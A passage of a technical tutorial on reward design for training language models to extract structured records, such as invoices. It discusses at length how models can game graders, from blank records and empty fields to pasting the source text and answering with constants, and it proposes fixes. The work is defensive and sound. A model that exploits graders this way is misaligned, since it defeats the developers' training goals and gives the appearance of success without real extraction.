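The −0.1 is a small weakness, however. In a group with one blank record and three unparseable answers, the blank record scores 0.1 higher than the others, and GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, would give it an advantage of +1.73. Feng and colleagues used a different algorithm, mirror descent policy optimisation, so this may not have affected their run.

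One copy of an internal Apple model with 3 billion parameters was trained with reinforcement learning on 14,000 examples, and a second copy was trained on the same examples with supervised fine-tuning for comparison. The field match used here allows fuzzy matches where the labels permit them.

| Training | Schema-valid | Fields matched | Records fully matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7% | 45.6% | 4.4% |
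| Reinforcement learning | 72.0% | 47.1% | 4.9% |
| Supervised, same 14,000 examples | 81.3% | 54.9% | 6.5% |
| Supervised, 50,000 other examples | 85.8% | 56.5% | 7.1% |
| Supervised on 50,000, then reinforcement learning | 86.6% | 56.9% | 6.9% |

Reinforcement learning raised validity by 13 percentage points but raised the share of matching fields by only 1.5 points, although nearly all the reward depended on values. Supervised training on the same examples improved both much more. Feng and colleagues suspect that a 3-billion-parameter model has little to learn from its own answers, whereas the supervised copy learned from answers written by much stronger models. Those models also drafted the benchmark's reference answers, so part of the supervised copy's lead may come from learning their wording.

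A value-based reward gives no credit for filler, but it cannot teach a model to read something it never reads correctly in its samples. For small models, the results support supervised training first, possibly followed by reinforcement learning.

The match score in *SO-Bench* divides by the number of reference fields. As Feng and colleagues point out, a model that adds many fields absent from the reference could still score highly. If the schema forbids extra keys, adding them incurs only the 20% schema penalty.

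### Two published rewards and the blank record

A reward can include a comparison with reference answers and still give filler a high score. *Think Inside the JSON* (Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova, 2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to turn manufacturing records into JSON. Its main reward averages two numbers. The first is the share of top-level keys, out of all those in either the output or the reference, whose values are equal in both. The second is the length of the shorter of the two divided by the length of the longer. The grader rounds the average to one decimal place.

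The length ratio is meant to reward completeness, but it gives credit even when every value is wrong. A record with four wrong values and the same length as the reference earns (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, so the TechSupplies record would earn about half marks on the Acme invoice.

A blank record's score depends on how the grader measures length, which the paper does not define. The published pseudocode takes the length of the parsed record, which in Python would be its number of top-level keys. A blank Acme record has all four keys, so it would also earn 0.5. If length means the number of characters, the blank record is about two-thirds as long as the true one and earns 0.3.

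Nested records make the problem worse because the comparison covers only top-level keys. The manufacturing records contain an identifier, a title, a level, a level type, and two lists, one of components and one of child sections, that hold most of the document. If these are the only top-level keys, a model that gets the first four right and returns both lists empty matches four of the six keys and has the full number of keys, so it earns 0.8 even though it omits nearly all the content.

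A second reward gives 1 point for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right tags. If a developer adds the two rewards together, a blank record in the right tags can score 1.5 out of 2.

None of this shows that the trained model wrote filler. On a test of 6,500 rows, it matched 62.4% of fields on average, compared with 42.9% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. But after the reinforcement learning, Agarwal and colleagues also gave the model supervised training on 10,000 examples. They didn't report its average field match between the two stages, so we can't tell from this result how the reward affected the model.

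The reward that Hu and Wu used for their recipe model is more lopsided, with 83% of the points going to structure. (A caption in the paper gives the maximum as 3.2 points instead of 2.9, which would lower that share to 75%.) The table compares a blank recipe with a damaged but informative one:

| Answer | Valid JSON | Required keys | Code block | Content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recipe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
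| Blank recipe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Correct recipe without its last brace | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 at most | 1.9 at most |

There is also a penalty for answers outside a set length range, which might catch the blank recipe. After weighting, it is 0.01 points.

The trained model did not learn to leave values blank. Its content score was 84.5%, compared with 80.0% for the same base model after supervised fine-tuning. Hu and Wu removed the validity, key and code-block terms one at a time, but not the content term, so it is unclear how much of that gain came from the content term. They also trained a version on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer was simply the valid one, and its content score still rose to 82.0%. So up to about half of the gain may have come from training on form.

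Hu and Wu examined 100 failed outputs from the supervised and reinforcement-trained models. The reinforcement-trained model's failures were mostly wrong values in valid JSON and minor formatting errors such as trailing commas. One would expect these errors to remain when content makes up only a sixth of the reward.

Both rewards would be safer if the structural terms were multipliers. A blank recipe would then score zero, and a correct recipe with a formatting fault could keep most of its points.

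### How loose matching rewards copied text

Even when a grader compares each value separately, the comparison may be so loose that a model can pass by copying the input. Two of OpenAI's four string-check operations, `like` and the case-insensitive `ilike`, return 1 if the model's text contains the reference. A model that pastes the whole invoice into the vendor field therefore passes, because the invoice contains the vendor's name. It can paste the same text into every string field and pass each check whose reference value appears word for word in the invoice.

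Short reference values make containment an even weaker check. In the questionnaire task, where the right answer may be "no", `ilike` would accept "unknown" because it contains "no". It would also accept "yes, no, needs review" for every question.

Fuzzy matching can also give incomplete answers high scores. OpenAI's sample Python grader scores answers with `WRatio`, a function from the string-matching library RapidFuzz, and divides the result by 100. One of the measures `WRatio` combines, `partial_ratio`, compares the shorter string with the best-matching stretch of the longer one, so it gives 100 whenever one string contains the other. `WRatio` reduces that score to 90 when one string is between 1.5 and 8 times as long as the other, and to 60 when it is longer still. In RapidFuzz's own example, which prepares the text the same way as OpenAI's sample, "cowboys" scores 90 against "Dallas Cowboys".

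The Acme invoice text is about six times as long as the vendor's name, so pasting it into the vendor field earns 0.90. Pasting in a page-long document would earn 0.60. The function treats the field value and the reference interchangeably, so a fragment of the answer scores as well as a longer text that contains the whole answer. The table compares four ways of scoring the vendor field when the reference is "Acme Corp".

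| Model's value | Exact match | `ilike` | `WRatio` / 100 | Word overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `"ACME Corp."` | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The whole invoice text | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| `"Corp"` | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| `"Apex Corp"` | 0 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| `"e"` | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| `""` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four methods score a blank vendor as 0, so a test that used only blank values would miss these faults. Under `WRatio`, a single letter scores 0.60, and a model that wrote "Corp" or "Ltd" for every company would score well on many invoices.

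Dates are just as easy to exploit, because most dates share characters. `WRatio` gives 2024-01-01 a score of 80 against 2024-03-15, so a model that wrote 2024-01-01 for every invoice from 2024 would lose little reward.

The worst case is a grader that applies `WRatio` to the whole record as text. A developer might do this by storing the correct JSON as the reference answer in OpenAI's sample. The blank Acme record then scores about 0.86, because it contains all the key names and `WRatio` gives high scores for shared words. This is close to schema-only grading, even though the grader uses the correct answer as its reference.

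Exact matching after normalisation avoids all of these faults, but it also rejects genuine misspellings. Where misspellings are common, the plain `ratio` function in RapidFuzz is safer because it compares the full strings. After the same text preparation, it would give the pasted invoice 0.27 and the letter "e" 0.20. The grader can also count any score below 0.9 as zero, which would give "Apex Corp" zero.

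OpenAI's combined grader for a name and an email address is a good starting point because it scores each field separately and tolerates misspellings only in the name. Structure earns no points, because the template reads values from a parsed record that exists only when the request specifies a response format, so a blank record scores zero. Developers who don't enforce the schema during sampling could add a third grader that returns 1 for a valid record and 0 otherwise, and change the formula to `valid * (name + email) / 2`.

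The pattern's `fuzzy_match` comparison for the name field needs checking before use, because OpenAI's guide says that it relies on RapidFuzz but not which function it uses. If the function is `WRatio`, the answer "Doe" scores 0.9 when the reference is "John Doe".

### When the reference answer is wrong

All of these comparisons assume that the reference answer is right. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026), a blog post, describes a dataset of military press releases from Afghanistan whose reference answers are not always right. The task is to extract fields such as the province, the type of event and the number of people captured. Of the 4,822 items, 197 spell one province "paktya", while others use the standard "paktia".

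A model that writes the standard spelling on one of those 197 items wrongly loses credit for that field, so with five fields and everything else correct, it scores 0.8. The effect on training can be larger than that 0.2 loss suggests. If three of four samples have "paktia" and one has "paktya", the misspelt answer gets a group advantage of +1.73 and the three correct ones get −0.58 each.

The post solves this with an alias table that maps "paktya" to "paktia" before the comparison, so that both spellings earn full marks. A developer who prefers one spelling can instead apply a small penalty to the other. An alias table can't fix rows that name a region such as "southern afghanistan" instead of a province, or rows that have several values in one cell. The developer has to correct or remove them.

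The post also suggests checking whether the province is one of Afghanistan's 34, using a list from an outside source because one compiled from the reference answers would include their mistakes. An answer that matches a correct reference already names a real province, so the grader doesn't need this second test to confirm that, although the post argues it does. If the grader adds the test as a bonus, a model can get the bonus by writing "kabul" every time. The test is more useful for finding bad rows in the reference data before training starts.

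Such errors can remain even after careful preparation. After people and a language model had checked the text records in their benchmark, Singh and colleagues reviewed five random samples of 100 and estimated that about 3% still had errors. They corrected the errors they found. Feng and colleagues had specialists inspect their benchmark at every stage, but did not have people verify their 114,000 training examples, which supplied the reference answers for the reward.

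If 3% of reference values are wrong, a model that reads every invoice perfectly scores 0.97 on average. It can earn more reward only by reproducing the errors.

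## How should a grader score fields that ought to be empty?

Many invoices have no discount, purchase order number or delivery date, so those fields are blank in the reference answers. A grader that compares every field with the reference gives credit for each correct blank. When most fields on a form should be blank, an empty record can therefore still score well.

If a form has 12 fields and a document fills in only 4 of them, a model that returns 12 nulls matches the 8 blank fields and scores 8/12, or 0.67. Another model tries to read the document. It gets 40% of the 4 present fields right (1.6 on average) and writes wrong values in the others. It also invents values for 35% of the 8 absent fields, leaving 5.2 correct blanks, so it scores (1.6 + 5.2)/12, or 0.57. If a single model sometimes produces each kind of answer, training on this score makes the empty record more likely.

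The empty record might be more useful than this weak reader's output, because only 1.6 of the 6.8 values the reader writes are right. But the training was supposed to improve the reading, and once every sample is blank, the model can learn nothing more about the four fields.

A model that extracts values more accurately has less incentive to stop filling in fields. Suppose four of 12 fields have values in the source. A model that gets three of them right, leaves the fourth blank and invents a value for one field that should be empty scores 10/12, or 0.83.

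### Leaving correct blanks out of the score

One remedy is to count only filled fields. Precision is the share of the model's values that are right, and recall is the share of the reference's values that the model got right. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × right values / (values the model wrote + values in the reference)

The weak reader has a precision of 1.6/6.8 (0.24), a recall of 1.6/4 (0.40) and an F1 of about 0.30. The empty record has no correct values, so its F1 is 0, and trying to fill in the fields now scores higher than leaving them all empty.

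Some scores called F1 work differently. Zhang and colleagues credit a correct null in both precision and recall, so for single-valued fields their F1 equals the share of fields matched. The empty record would score 0.67 on this form. Crediting correct nulls is reasonable in a benchmark that needs to measure how often a model invents values, but using this score as a training reward would again reward empty records.

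If the reference and the model's record are both blank, F1 is undefined because its numerator and denominator are both zero. When the reference is blank, graders usually give 1 if the model's record is also blank and 0 otherwise. *GutenOCR* (2026) scores text detection this way on pages with nothing to find, and *AgenticOCR* (2026) uses the same rule as a training reward. The choice of convention can decide how methods compare. In *Probe, Don't Prompt* (2026), one method scored 93.7% and another 0.0% on queries with nothing to extract, and the paper attributes the size of that gap partly to its convention for empty references.

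The scoring rule has to depend on whether the reference, rather than the answer, is empty. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes reward terms that returned a fixed middle score when they had nothing to compare, which gave an empty answer a quarter of the total reward. Those terms now return zero in that case. But if the reference is empty, giving every answer zero would score an invented value the same as a correct blank.

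F1 also penalizes invented values fairly lightly. One invented value on a blank document lowers the score from 1 to 0, but beside four right values it lowers the score only from 1 to 0.89. Adding a value with probability q of being right adds 2q to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it helps roughly when q is more than half the current F1. The weak reader therefore gains from any guess with more than a 15% chance of being right, and even a near-perfect reader gains from one with more than a 50% chance.

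Recall alone does not penalize extra values. *MedRepBench* (2025) describes a reward for reading medical reports that averages recall over five fields, with no stated penalty for extra items. Under the reward as described, a guess can raise the score but not lower it.

### Five results for one field

A grader can instead set a separate price for each outcome:

| | The model writes a value | The model leaves a blank |
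|---|---|---|
| The reference has a value | Correct value, or a misreading | Omission |
| The reference is blank | Invention | Correct blank |

Ferguson and colleagues point out that omission and invention carry different risks, because one loses true information and the other introduces false information. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* advises developers to decide which is worse before they write the reward, and suggests penalizing inventions more heavily if a false value does more harm. An invented bank account number could send a payment to a stranger, while a missing one only delays it.

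The grader has to recognise a blank before it can apply these scores. *A Multi-Layer Reference-Free Completeness Framework for Retrieval Tuning in ESG KPI Extraction* (2026) counts an empty response as null, along with "na", "n/a", "null", "none", "nan" and any JSON record whose text values are all such words. Without a list like this, the grader would treat "N/A" in an absent field as an invented value. The list needs exceptions, though, because "NA" in a country field is the code for Namibia.

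Omissions are hard to find unless the grader has a reference answer. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) had a verification panel check model judges' complaints about clinical notes. The panel upheld 24.6% of the alleged fabrications but only 6.1% of the alleged omissions. According to the paper, this is because an omission leaves no text for a judge to point at.

### When a guess is worth making

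Suppose a right value earns 1, a blank earns 0 and a wrong value earns −c. If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, writing it earns p − c(1 − p) on average. That is more than the blank earns only when:

p > c/(1 + c)

With c = 1, the model gains by answering when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With c = 3, the threshold is 75%, and with c = 0, any chance of being right is enough.

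*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the penalty from a confidence threshold. If a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds t, the penalty for a wrong answer should be t/(1 − t). (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) It also recommends stating the threshold in the prompt, since a model can't be expected to follow an unstated one. An extraction prompt could set a threshold of 0.9 for account numbers and 0.5 for descriptions.

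The threshold rises if a correct blank also earns credit. Let a be the probability that the field really is blank and b the credit for leaving it so. A blank then earns ab on average, and writing a value pays only when:

p > (c + ab)/(1 + c)

With c = 1 and a = 0.2, a credit of 0.3 raises the threshold from 50% to 53%, and a full point raises it to 60%. If the field is blank half the time and the model can't tell when, a full point raises the threshold to 75%. A guess can then be right at most half the time, so the model scores highest by never answering.

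### Two null-handling rewards

In *From Recognition to Reasoning*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used rewards of this kind to train models on receipts. Their dataset has 10,656 images and 19 fields, many of them legitimately empty, such as the departure city on a restaurant bill. If both the model and the reference have a value, the field gets a similarity score between 0 and 1. A correct blank scores 0.3, omitting a value that is in the reference scores 0, and inventing a value for an empty field scores −0.5. They kept the score for correct blanks low because a higher one could teach the model to return empty strings everywhere.

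The table applies four scoring methods to the 12-field form. For simplicity, it gives misreadings a similarity of zero.

| Scoring method | Empty record | Weak reader | Better reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fields matched | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| F1 over filled fields | 0 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Right 1, blank 0, wrong −1 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.17 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

Even with a credit of 0.3, the weak reader scores slightly lower than a model that leaves every field empty. The credit would have to fall below about 0.07 for the weak reader to score higher. Wang and colleagues probably avoided the problem by starting with supervised training, after which their models already read most fields correctly.

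After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-VL-8B's overall precision rose from 83.2% to 87.9%, and its overall F1 rose from 77.4% to 79.5%. On the 2,000 test receipts, false positives fell from 410 to 128 for the invoice date and from 398 to 142 for the invoice number. The baseline had only supervised training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the four reward values.

Some of the gain in precision came from returning fewer values. For line items, the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B became more precise (67.6% to 74.8%), but its F1 fell from 64.8% to 62.2%, which implies that its recall fell from about 62% to 53%. A 2-billion-parameter model's overall F1 dropped from 65.0% to 44.7%. Its reward also fell sharply during training, which suggests that training was unstable rather than that the model was being rewarded for blanks.

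The reward has two gaps. A wrong value never scores lower than a missing one, so when a field certainly has a value, guessing is never worse than leaving it blank. The evaluation rules behind the reward also treat zero and an empty string as equal in money fields. A default 0 can therefore pass as a correct blank, although "no tax due" and "tax not stated" mean different things to an accountant.

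A developer's bug report, *reinforce(gspo) training didn't yield any improments* (2025), includes the full code of a less successful reward. The task had 12 fields in two sections, and the developer used 330 labelled samples and a model with 0.6 billion parameters. A matching null earned the same full point as a matching value. The reward subtracted 0.2 points per field when the model invented a section that should have been null, but an invented value inside a section that did exist scored zero.

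Over ten passes through the data, the average reward on the evaluation set rose from 2.373 to 2.379 out of 3. More than 60% of the groups had identical rewards throughout, so they gave the model nothing to learn from. The starting reward was 79% of the maximum, although the developer put the model's accuracy at about 43%. Credit for matching nulls may explain part of that difference.

The code also replaces any answer it can't parse with a record in which both sections are null. When the reference is null too, gibberish earns the full 3 points from the main reward and can lose only a separate format reward worth up to 1 point. A grader should give parse failures a score of zero before it handles nulls.

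### Why training can overshoot

The threshold c/(1 + c) describes what the best policy does, but training may not find that policy. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that a model can drift into refusing every question, even those it could answer well. This can happen if answering every question would lose points on average and the model's decisions to answer are linked across questions. Penalties on hard questions then make it less willing to answer easy ones too.

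Recovery is slow because the reward for answering can affect the model only when it answers. As answers become rare, the influence of that reward and the pull of the KL penalty shrink towards zero by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero to zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

Che and colleagues tested this on trivia questions with Qwen2.5-1.5B. They tracked 500 held-out questions that the model got right 94–97% of the time when forced to answer. The model's median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

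GRPO can also change the threshold. If only one sample in a group contains an answer, dividing by the standard deviation makes its advantage equally large whether it is right or wrong, whatever the value of c. The effective penalty becomes 1 and the threshold 50%. Training with c = 3 would then encourage guesses that are 60% likely to be right, which the reward is meant to discourage. Dr. GRPO avoids this by omitting the division. The effect is probably weaker in a 12-field record, because the other fields also contribute to the standard deviation.

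Che and colleagues deliberately built a training mix in which blanket answering loses points, and they tested a single decision to answer or refuse, not JSON fields. Other results with similar rewards are mixed:

- In *TruthRL* (2025), a right-or-wrong reward drove abstention almost to zero, while rewards of 1, 0 and −1 kept it at a useful level.
- *KARL* (2026) reports that the same three rewards can make a model abstain on everything.
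- *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" on medical multiple-choice questions. Granite-3.3-2B never abstained at −0.5 and always abstained at +0.3. At +0.3, Qwen-3-4B abstained on only 41% of questions.
- *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave admitted uncertainty the same full credit as a right answer. With a moderate KL penalty, the model still abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong.

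No single reward for a blank works for every model. *TIAR* (2026) adjusts the reward to the difficulty of each question, from +1 when all the model's attempts fail to −1 when all succeed. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) bases the reward on the model's success rate before training and lowers it if refusals become too common. In extraction, a developer could estimate that success rate separately for each field.

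Che and colleagues propose training the model without an option to abstain. The model always answers and reports its confidence, and software discards low-confidence answers after deployment. In their small model, this raised both accuracy and the share of questions answered. For extraction, the possible answers would have to include "the document does not state this", because a correct blank is an answer about the document rather than an abstention.

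### How often models invent values for blank fields

Several studies of extraction have measured how often models invent values, though the models they tested are not known to have been trained with schema-only graders. On handwritten forms, *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026) found that most models identified at least 85% of the empty fields. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified 93%, so it filled in 7% of the fields that should have been blank. In *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data*, a study of breast cancer reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced false positives in 21 of 864 synthetic cases, or 2.4%.

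The invention rate depends heavily on which fields are in the denominator. *Scaling sensor metadata extraction for exposure health using LLMs* reports a median rate of 2.63%, which is 1 of the 38 attributes recorded for each sensor. If only 10 of those attributes were absent from the source, that one invention would be 10% of the fields where invention was possible.

In some settings, models may omit values more often than they invent them. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* tested older models on systematic reviews. Missing data made up 83% of GPT-4o's errors on study outcomes, and fabricated data 4.5%. On receipts, Wang and colleagues counted 516 hallucinations from Gemini-3-Pro and 248 from their trained 4-billion-parameter model. The trained model's most common error was a missing value (849 cases). A single accuracy figure would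 not show this difference in behaviour.

### Giving the schema an honest blank

None of these prices can work if the schema forces the model to invent something. The simplest change is to make the field nullable but keep its key required:

```json
"delivery_date": {"type": ["string", "null"]}
```

A model that can return null for a missing date can also return null for any date that is hard to read, so the grader should credit a null only when the reference is also null.

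A null also can't distinguish a document that gives no date from a date the model couldn't make out. A status field can:

```json
"delivery_date": {"status": "not_stated", "value": null}
```

The permitted statuses might be "found", "not_stated" and "unreadable". If "unreadable" earned as much as "not_stated", a model could use it for every difficult field, so "unreadable" should earn nothing when the annotator could read the value. The grader should also reject records whose status and value conflict, such as "not_stated" next to a date.

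Placeholders agreed in advance are a weaker solution. Feng and colleagues prompted models to write "#" in a required text field when the value is missing, and to choose the first option in an `enum` field unless the schema specifies a default. Software can recognise "#" as a blank, but if the first option in a currency field is "EUR", it can't tell whether the currency was euros or missing.

For documents that aren't invoices at all, the schema can offer a separate branch such as `insufficient_info`, which *Structured output generating meaningless data* recommends. This is the easiest option to abuse, because one choice skips all 12 fields, much as Shopify's assistant learned to explain why it couldn't help. Suppose the branch earns 1 when the document is unusable and 0 otherwise, while extraction earns an average F1 of F on usable documents and 0 on the rest. If the model thinks the document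 is unusable with probability u, the branch pays better when:

u > F/(1 + F)

The weak reader, with an F1 of 0.30, scores better by leaving a field empty once the chance that it should be empty exceeds 23%. For a reader with an F1 of 0.90, the threshold is 47%. Cutting the credit for a correctly empty field to 0.3 would raise the weak reader's threshold to 50%.

### Balancing filled and blank fields

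OpenAI warns that a dataset in which one label dominates can lead the model to guess that label, and advises developers to balance the data or give rare cases more weight. *PushupBench* (2026) shows this in a video-counting task, where the most common answer in the training data was 10 and some versions of the model collapsed to answering "10" every time. In extraction, the dominant label is often null. If 95% of invoices have no purchase order number, a model that always leaves that field blank gets it right 95% of the time.

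Choosing documents that balance 12 fields at once is hard, so a grader can instead score the fields that should be filled separately from those that should be blank, then average the two scores. On the 12-field form, the empty record then earns (0 + 1)/2 = 0.50 and the weak reader earns (0.40 + 0.65)/2 = 0.53. The difference is small, but the weak reader can no longer raise its score by returning an empty record.

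A model trained on too few blank fields can instead learn to invent values. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* cites a report that models fine-tuned on randomised trials invented trial details when given papers that were not trials. A training set for invoices should therefore include some documents with missing fields and a few that aren't invoices.

The blanks in the reference answers also need checking, because if an annotator overlooks a value, the grader will count a model's correct answer as invented. *TyDi QA-WANA* (2025), a question-answering benchmark, uses three annotators for each evaluation question and treats the answer as null only if at least two found nothing. In the sensor study, experts sometimes disagreed at first about whether the paper supported a model's value, then accepted it and corrected the reference. A developer with only one annotator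 per document can at least recheck the fields where the reference is blank but most of the model's samples agree on a value.

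## What can a grader check when there is no reference answer?

Most of a company's invoices have no correct record stored beside them, and schema-only grading is attractive because nobody has to write one. Without reference answers, a grader can still compare values with the source text, with each other, with an outside list or with the records for other documents, and it can ask a second model. Each check rejects some filler, but none can prove that a value is right. The examples below use a longer version of the Acme invoice:

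```
Acme Corp                     Invoice date: 2024-03-15
Bill to: Harlow Design Ltd    Due date:     2024-04-14
Desk        1,000.00
Lamp          150.00
Tax           100.00
Total       1,250.00 USD
```

### Grounding: is the value in the source?

The simplest grounding check requires each value to appear in the source text. It rejects "Northgate Supplies", "N/A" and a date of 1970-01-01, because none of them appears on the invoice.

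A grader can check whether each value appears in the source text, but simple substring matching accepts a blank record. In Python, `"" in source` is true for every source, and an amount of 0 converted to text matches the "0" in "1,250.00". The grader therefore has to count blanks as unsupported, compare whole words and whole numbers, and normalise dates before comparing them. Even then, it rejects correct values that the model had to work out, such as a due date calculated from "payment within 30 days".

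A model can still pass by copying the whole invoice into a field, because the check only requires that the value appear in the invoice. A length limit prevents this, but a short piece of text from the invoice still passes in the wrong field. For example, "Harlow Design Ltd" passes as the vendor, 150 passes as the total, and the due date passes as the invoice date.

A stricter design makes the model quote its evidence:

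```json
"amount": {"value": 1250.00, "quote": "Total 1,250.00 USD"}
```

The grader can then require that the quote be short, occur in the source, contain the value, and have a suitable label, such as "Total", in it or close by. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that scores an amount higher when it appears beside its proper label. The paper gives only illustrative figures, so it doesn't show how well this works.

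The distance that counts as "close by" should depend on the document. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) check legal citations that a model extracts from Italian tax-court judgments. One of their tests accepts a citation if its number appears in the judgment within 100 characters of its year. That distance works in a long judgment, but the tutorial's one-line Acme invoice has only 58 characters, so every label would be close to every value. Vendor names are even harder to check this way, because a company's name at the top of an invoice often has no label.

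*Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026) shows that stricter rules can reject correct values. The model had to support each value with a verbatim quote from satellite test records, and a program that used no model checked the quotes. One wrong value, 65 g, passed the general check because the quoted sentence contained "65 g". Only a rule written for that field, which checked for wording about aborts, removed it. But 53 of the 61 values that the field-specific rules deleted were correct. A grader with such rules would at first withhold credit from many right answers, though this might happen less often if the model learned during training to choose quotes that pass.

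Fuzzy matching relaxes the rule for quotes, but someone has to choose a similarity threshold. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) compared a model's quotes with text parsed from scientific PDFs. It counted 7.74% of the quotes as hallucinations at a threshold of 80% similarity and 6.14% at 70%. When quotes from tables and figures were excluded, the rates fell to 1.44% and 0.63%. Many of the failures may therefore have occurred because tables and figures are hard to match to parsed text. A grader that treated all of them as hallucinations would discourage the model from reading tables.

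### What happens when grounding becomes a reward

In *EAGER*, Adjali, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a grounding reward to train a 7-billion-parameter model to extract events from text. The model has to find the word that signals an event, such as an attack, and the event's arguments, which are the people, places and things involved. The reward averages the share of extracted signal words that appear verbatim in the source and the share of extracted arguments that do. Either share is zero if the model extracts nothing of that kind. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model identified the right type of event.

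Adjali and colleagues added this to a reward that already compared answers with reference answers. The average F1 across seven datasets rose from 27.36 to 28.73, but F1 fell on three of them. The model also left out 2,422 more arguments than before, the largest such increase from any reward they tested.

The formula helps to explain the omissions. If a model writes four arguments and three occur in the source, the argument share is 0.75, and dropping the unsupported one raises it to 1. In this experiment, the comparison with reference answers still penalised missing values. A grader that checked only grounding would not, so a model could earn full marks by copying one easy value and leaving the other fields null.

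Dividing by the number of fields in the schema would remove that incentive, but it would also penalise a correct null on an invoice with no due date. The grader can't distinguish a correct null from an omission without checking the document. A partial solution is to search the document for labels and deduct points if, for example, "Due date:" appears but the model returned null for that field.

### Consistency: do the values agree with each other?

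A grader can check whether the values taken from the invoice are consistent with each other. The prices of the desk and the lamp plus the tax should equal the total within a cent, and the invoice date should not fall after the due date. The sum check catches a total of 1,205 in an otherwise correct record, as well as the lamp's price in the total field.

Checking that the line items and tax add up to the total doesn't catch a record with no line items, no tax and a total of zero, because both sides are zero. A single invented item called "Goods" for $1,250, with no tax, also adds up, as does any real invoice the model has memorised.

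Check digits provide a similar test for account and card numbers. Payment cards use the Luhn formula, which doubles every second digit, adds up the digits of the results and requires a total divisible by 10. A card number with a single misread digit always fails, but sixteen zeros pass. International bank account numbers (IBANs) use a stronger rule based on the remainder after division by 97. All zeros fail this rule, and an invented number has only about a 1 in 97 chance of passing, but a valid IBAN that the model reproduces from somewhere else always passes.

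Consistency rules are better at finding misreadings than at finding filler. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) applied such checks to material properties extracted from scientific papers. One check uses a physical law that links three of the extracted values, as quantity times price gives the amount on an invoice. It found a value about ten times too small, which suggested a unit error and how to correct it. Another check compares each stored number with its source text, and it found some that were 100 times smaller than the values in the text. An invoice grader could likewise keep the quoted "1,250.00" and compare the parsed number with it.

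Five of the flagged values in that dataset were correct. In four cases, a correct value conflicted with a wrong one from the same source, and the check couldn't distinguish them. Similarly, if a supplier adds up an invoice wrongly, a faithful record of it fails the sum check, and a model can score higher by changing the total. Because of this, and because zeros pass so easily, it is safer to deduct points for inconsistency than to award them for consistency.

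### Lookup: does the value exist?

A lookup check requires the value to appear on an outside list, such as a company's approved suppliers or the official currency codes. It catches invented names and misread codes. The list of Afghan provinces in *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* is one example.

A model can pass that check by writing "kabul" every time, and adding a grounding check may not help much. The post's sample press release has the dateline "KABUL" but reports arrests in Kandahar, so the wrong answer "kabul" is both on the list and in the text.

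Many official lists also contain placeholder codes. XXX is a valid currency code that means no currency, and the medical code R69 stands for an unspecified illness. A developer should remove such entries from the grader's list or accept them only with supporting evidence.

Li's restaurant benchmark, OrderBench, has a more detailed lookup that lists each menu item's sizes, default ingredients, permitted additions and removals, allergens and dietary tags. The verifier can therefore reject the burger with pineapple, which a grounding check would accept.

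OrderBench's full verifier compares each order with a known correct one as well. A grader that kept only the menu and safety rules would leave three gaps:

- A permitted but wrong order passes. One customer wanted two vegan bowls, "only one with avocado", and a model put avocado in both.
- The record has a field for the customer's allergies and diet, which the model fills in. If the grader takes the allergy from that field, the model can pass an unsafe order by leaving the field empty. The grader has to look for allergies in the customer's own words.
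- A request for clarification with no items breaks no rule at all.

Li advises developers to block any order that fails the verifier and to ask the customer instead of repairing safety-critical fields automatically. That is sensible for live orders, but as a training reward it makes asking for clarification the safest answer to every order. A yes-or-no label on each order, recording whether the restaurant should accept it, would be enough to penalise needless questions.

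### Does the record change with the document?

Different invoices should usually produce different records. A grader can compare the records in a training batch and deduct points when the model returns the same one for several documents. This catches a model that always returns the same TechSupplies record, even though that record satisfies the schema, its amounts add up and it names a real company.

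The rule should apply to whole records, since many invoices correctly share a currency or a vendor. Even then, two monthly bills for the same subscription may differ only in their dates. The check catches only constant outputs, so a model can pass it by inventing a new vendor each time, copying the first two words of each document, or adding a cent to the amount.

OpenAI's Python grader receives one answer and one dataset row, so it can't compare records from different prompts. A developer can work around this by storing a second, unrelated invoice in each row. If the record fits the unrelated invoice as well as the one in the prompt, it probably doesn't depend on the source.

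Grounding already catches most constants in names and amounts. The comparison is more useful for fields whose values don't appear in the text, such as a category or a yes-or-no answer. It would expose a model that answers "yes" to every security question, although the grader would need some idea of how often "yes" is correct.

### Asking a second model

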